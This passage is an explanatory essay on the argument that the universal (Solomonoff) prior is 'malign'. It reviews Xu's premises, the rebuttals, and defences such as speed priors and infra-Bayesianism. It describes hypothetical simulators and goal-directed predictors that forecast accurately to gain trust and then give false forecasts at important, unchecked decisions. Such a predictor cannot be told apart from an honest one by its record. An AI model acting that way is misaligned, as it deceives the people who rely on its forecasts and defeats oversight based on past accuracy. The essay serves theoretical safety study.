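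His remedy is to give the learner a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better. Nobody can write that prior down, so he proposes to learn it from people. Let Z be a text of background beliefs, such as rules of logic, ways of extending trends and estimates of important quantities. The learner searches for the text that maximises

log₂ prior(Z) + Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z),

where the xᵢ are questions and the yᵢ are their known answers. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. A person can judge how plausible Z is, and how likely one answer would be if Z were true, without reading the whole data set. Neural networks learn to imitate these judgements, and the learner uses the best text to answer new questions as a person would.

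This would help with hidden quantities because Z describes the world in words that people understand. But if the text is short enough for one person to use, the learner can do only what a person could do with it. Christiano hopes that AI systems could help people judge longer texts. The hypothesis class also excludes any truth that nobody can express in such a text, so misspecification returns.

### Reasoners who want something from the learner

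In 2016 Christiano made a more worrying version of this argument, in which the reasoners forecast well in order to influence the learner. Mark Xu sets it out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), starting from the fact that the shortest program for a task can be roundabout. For example, if a language requires every character to be typed ten times, the shortest way to write almost any program is to switch to an ordinary language with a single command and write the rest in that.

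Suppose a learner uses the universal prior to forecast what someone will type. One program simulates the typist, another simulates the Earth and a third simulates the whole universe. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the typist types. The argument that the universal prior is "malign" has five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings arise.
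2. Some of these beings want to influence decisions in other universes.
3. They can work out who uses the universal prior and what those learners observe.
4. Their programs are short enough to compete with a direct description of the learner's world.
5. They can forecast correctly until an important decision, then make the forecast that suits them.

If all five are true, these beings may control some of the learner's most important forecasts.

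For the first premise, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes. Allowing 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads the output from one cell, he estimates a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. But nobody has shown that an 8-byte pattern would lead to intelligent life. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) adds that life probably has to arise fairly early, since it can take many bits to specify a very late moment. Xu correctly replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the beings would have to exist and be in control at a moment specified by one of those numbers.

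The second premise is about motives. Simulating other universes takes resources that the beings could use for themselves, and beings with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that beings in a universe with vast resources might give up relatively little by doing this. If the beings in a hundred equally influential universes wanted different things, each group could act with a probability of 1%, so that usually at most a few groups would interfere at a time. *Changing my mind* suggests that caring so much about other possible universes may be a philosophical mistake. Even so, the argument requires only one simple universe whose inhabitants make that mistake.

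### Whether the reasoners can know enough

The third premise is hard to reconcile with the incomputability of the universal prior. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that beings inside a program cannot calculate the prior, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could therefore influence the exact prior without knowing what its users will do. At most they can simulate learners that use an approximation, but a practical approximation would penalise slow programs. A program that has to simulate a universe before its first forecast is extremely slow, so the beings could not influence those learners.

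Simulating the learner also leads to a loop. The learner considers the beings' own program, so a full simulation of the learner includes a simulation of the beings. That inner simulation runs more slowly than the beings themselves, so it would never reach their present, and they could not use it to look up which forecast to make next.

One commenter replies that the beings don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without creating a second government and ten more experts. A chess program can also play quite well if it assumes that moves far ahead will be random. nostalgebraist's question is whether small errors in such a guess stay small. In some physical problems they do not. For example, a very thin layer of air next to a wing behaves differently from the rest, and a calculation that leaves it out gives badly wrong results for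 the wing.

Another commenter considers beings who share a reflective oracle with the learner. If they try to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, it answers at random, and their message may be noise. Later replies point out that this doesn't show that every message would be noise. The commenters agree that the problem needs a proper mathematical model, but none of them supplies one. The expert example shows that one can influence a process without simulating it, but the beings would need to predict particular decisions in another universe in great detail, which is much harder.

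### Whose program is shorter

The fourth premise depends on a peculiarity of the universal prior. Its hypotheses have to produce the learner's observations, so a direct description needs both a world and the place in it where the observations occur. In a comment that *Changing my mind* quotes, Wei Dai compares the two descriptions for the case where both universes have the same laws of physics:

- direct: laws + how our world began + where the learner is
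- indirect: laws + how the beings' world began + where the simulation is

The beings' technology and plans add nothing to the length of the indirect description, because they develop from that world's starting conditions. Neither description is obviously longer.

The beings may have an advantage in the last item. Under the universal prior, observations could come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so the direct description needs bits to pick out a learner. The beings simulate only learners whose decisions matter to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that favours the beings' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the beings would gain a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

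*Changing my mind* grants that the beings save some bits here, but the indirect description also has to include how their world began, and nobody knows whether that adds more bits than the beings save. A critic of Xu's article adds that nobody has properly compared the number of universes with such beings to the number of users of the prior. The descriptions might be thousands of bits long, so the uncertainty about their lengths could easily exceed an advantage of 30 or 40 bits. This premise seems to be the least settled of the five.

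### When the errors come

One objection to the fifth premise is that a program that forecasts correctly and then stops has to contain the time of the change, which makes it longer. Xu replies that the beings decide on the change themselves, through the same reasoning that makes them good forecasters, so nobody has to write it into the program.

A better objection relies on the bound on total error. A reviewer of Xu's article argues that with enough data, the beings can't keep any influence in a computable world, because each false forecast reduces their weight. Suppose the beings' program starts 35 bits ahead of the truth, and each false forecast gives the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand. Each one then reduces their lead by about 10 bits, so they are about 5 bits ahead after three such forecasts and 5 bits behind after the fourth.

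This limit is much less comforting if one forecast can do permanent damage. It also applies only if the learner finds out what happened. Another commenter pointed out that the beings could save their false forecasts for important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback, where lying would not count against them. The reviewer largely accepted this and restated the requirement as being able to tell which decision is right in every kind of case the beings could recognise.

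Commenters on *Changing my mind* had the same disagreement in 2025. One preferred to think about a computable learner that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The bound on total error still holds against every program within those limits, and the commenter took this as a reason to trust the learner's forecasts. Another offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how such a bound could rule out programs with goals. The second commenter is right about the theorem, because it limits only the total error, and a program with goals can stay well below that limit while choosing when to be wrong.

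Wei Dai adds that the beings need not interfere with every simulation. They could leave one copy of our world alone and keep starting new simulations from it, so a long record without interference would not be evidence against them. *Changing my mind* replies that moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, since there are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits. If the beings act only at such moments, the learner should eventually conclude that nobody will interfere. But that could take many years, and the beings' influence would be greatest around the important decisions.

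The simulators might not have to make a false forecast. If the learner believes that they will punish it for choosing a certain action, it may never choose that action and so never find out whether the belief is true. The hell in the dogmatic prior works the same way, but here someone has a reason to create it.

### Simulations without the universal prior

The universal prior may not be essential to the argument. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an honest machine that forecasts the results of decisions. People ask the machine whether their president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. The machine reasons that other civilisations may have created many low-compute simulations of this moment to influence machines like itself, so it is probably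 in one.

Suppose the machine puts the probability of a simulation at 90%. In the real world, there is a 90% chance that the president would approve of war and a 20% chance that he would approve of giving in. The simulators always show approval for giving in and never for war. The machine therefore forecasts a 9% chance of approval after war and a 92% chance after giving in, so the people give in.

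The machine's answer was correct given its beliefs, but the people asked the wrong question. They care mostly about what happens if their world is real, because far more depends on the decision in that case. If the decision matters a million times more in the real world, weighting by importance turns odds of 9 to 1 for a simulation into odds of about 110,000 to 1 for the real world. The advice is then to go to war. The machine still assigns the same probability to being in a simulation, but that probability now hardly affects the decision.

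In a review posted under Xu's article, Vanessa Kosoy similarly thinks the danger exists for any powerful learner that prefers simple hypotheses, describes the world only through its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist. Her remedy is a version of infra-Bayesianism whose hypotheses don't have to include the place where the observations occur. The beings would then lose most of their advantage, though they would remain in the class of hypotheses. Another commenter doubts that this is enough. Methods that rely on caution, such as keeping every hypothesis above some threshold, stop working if the beings outweigh the truth by more than about a billion to one.

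Xu discusses two other defences. A speed prior would give less weight to programs that simulate whole universes, though a fast program might still contain a slower one with aims of its own. The learner's designers could also choose its machine based on a very precise historical detail, so that the beings would need to run a simulation that takes a lot of computation to find out which version of the prior to influence.

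Most people in these discussions doubt that the argument matters much in practice. *Changing my mind* suggests that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice", and the article about the forecasting machine predicts no real-world effect in the near future. Kosoy is more worried because she expects the danger to grow as a learner gets better at reasoning.

Limits on running time would probably remove most simulated civilisations, but they would also remove the true description of our own universe, which takes far too long to simulate. The best remaining hypotheses would be shortcuts that forecast well without describing the world accurately. The commenter who favours such limits doesn't mind, because science also relies on shortcuts and they only want a computable predictor that works. The other commenter asks how anyone would know that the predictor has no goals of its own. Nobody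 could tell from its record of good forecasts, since a predictor with goals could have the same record.
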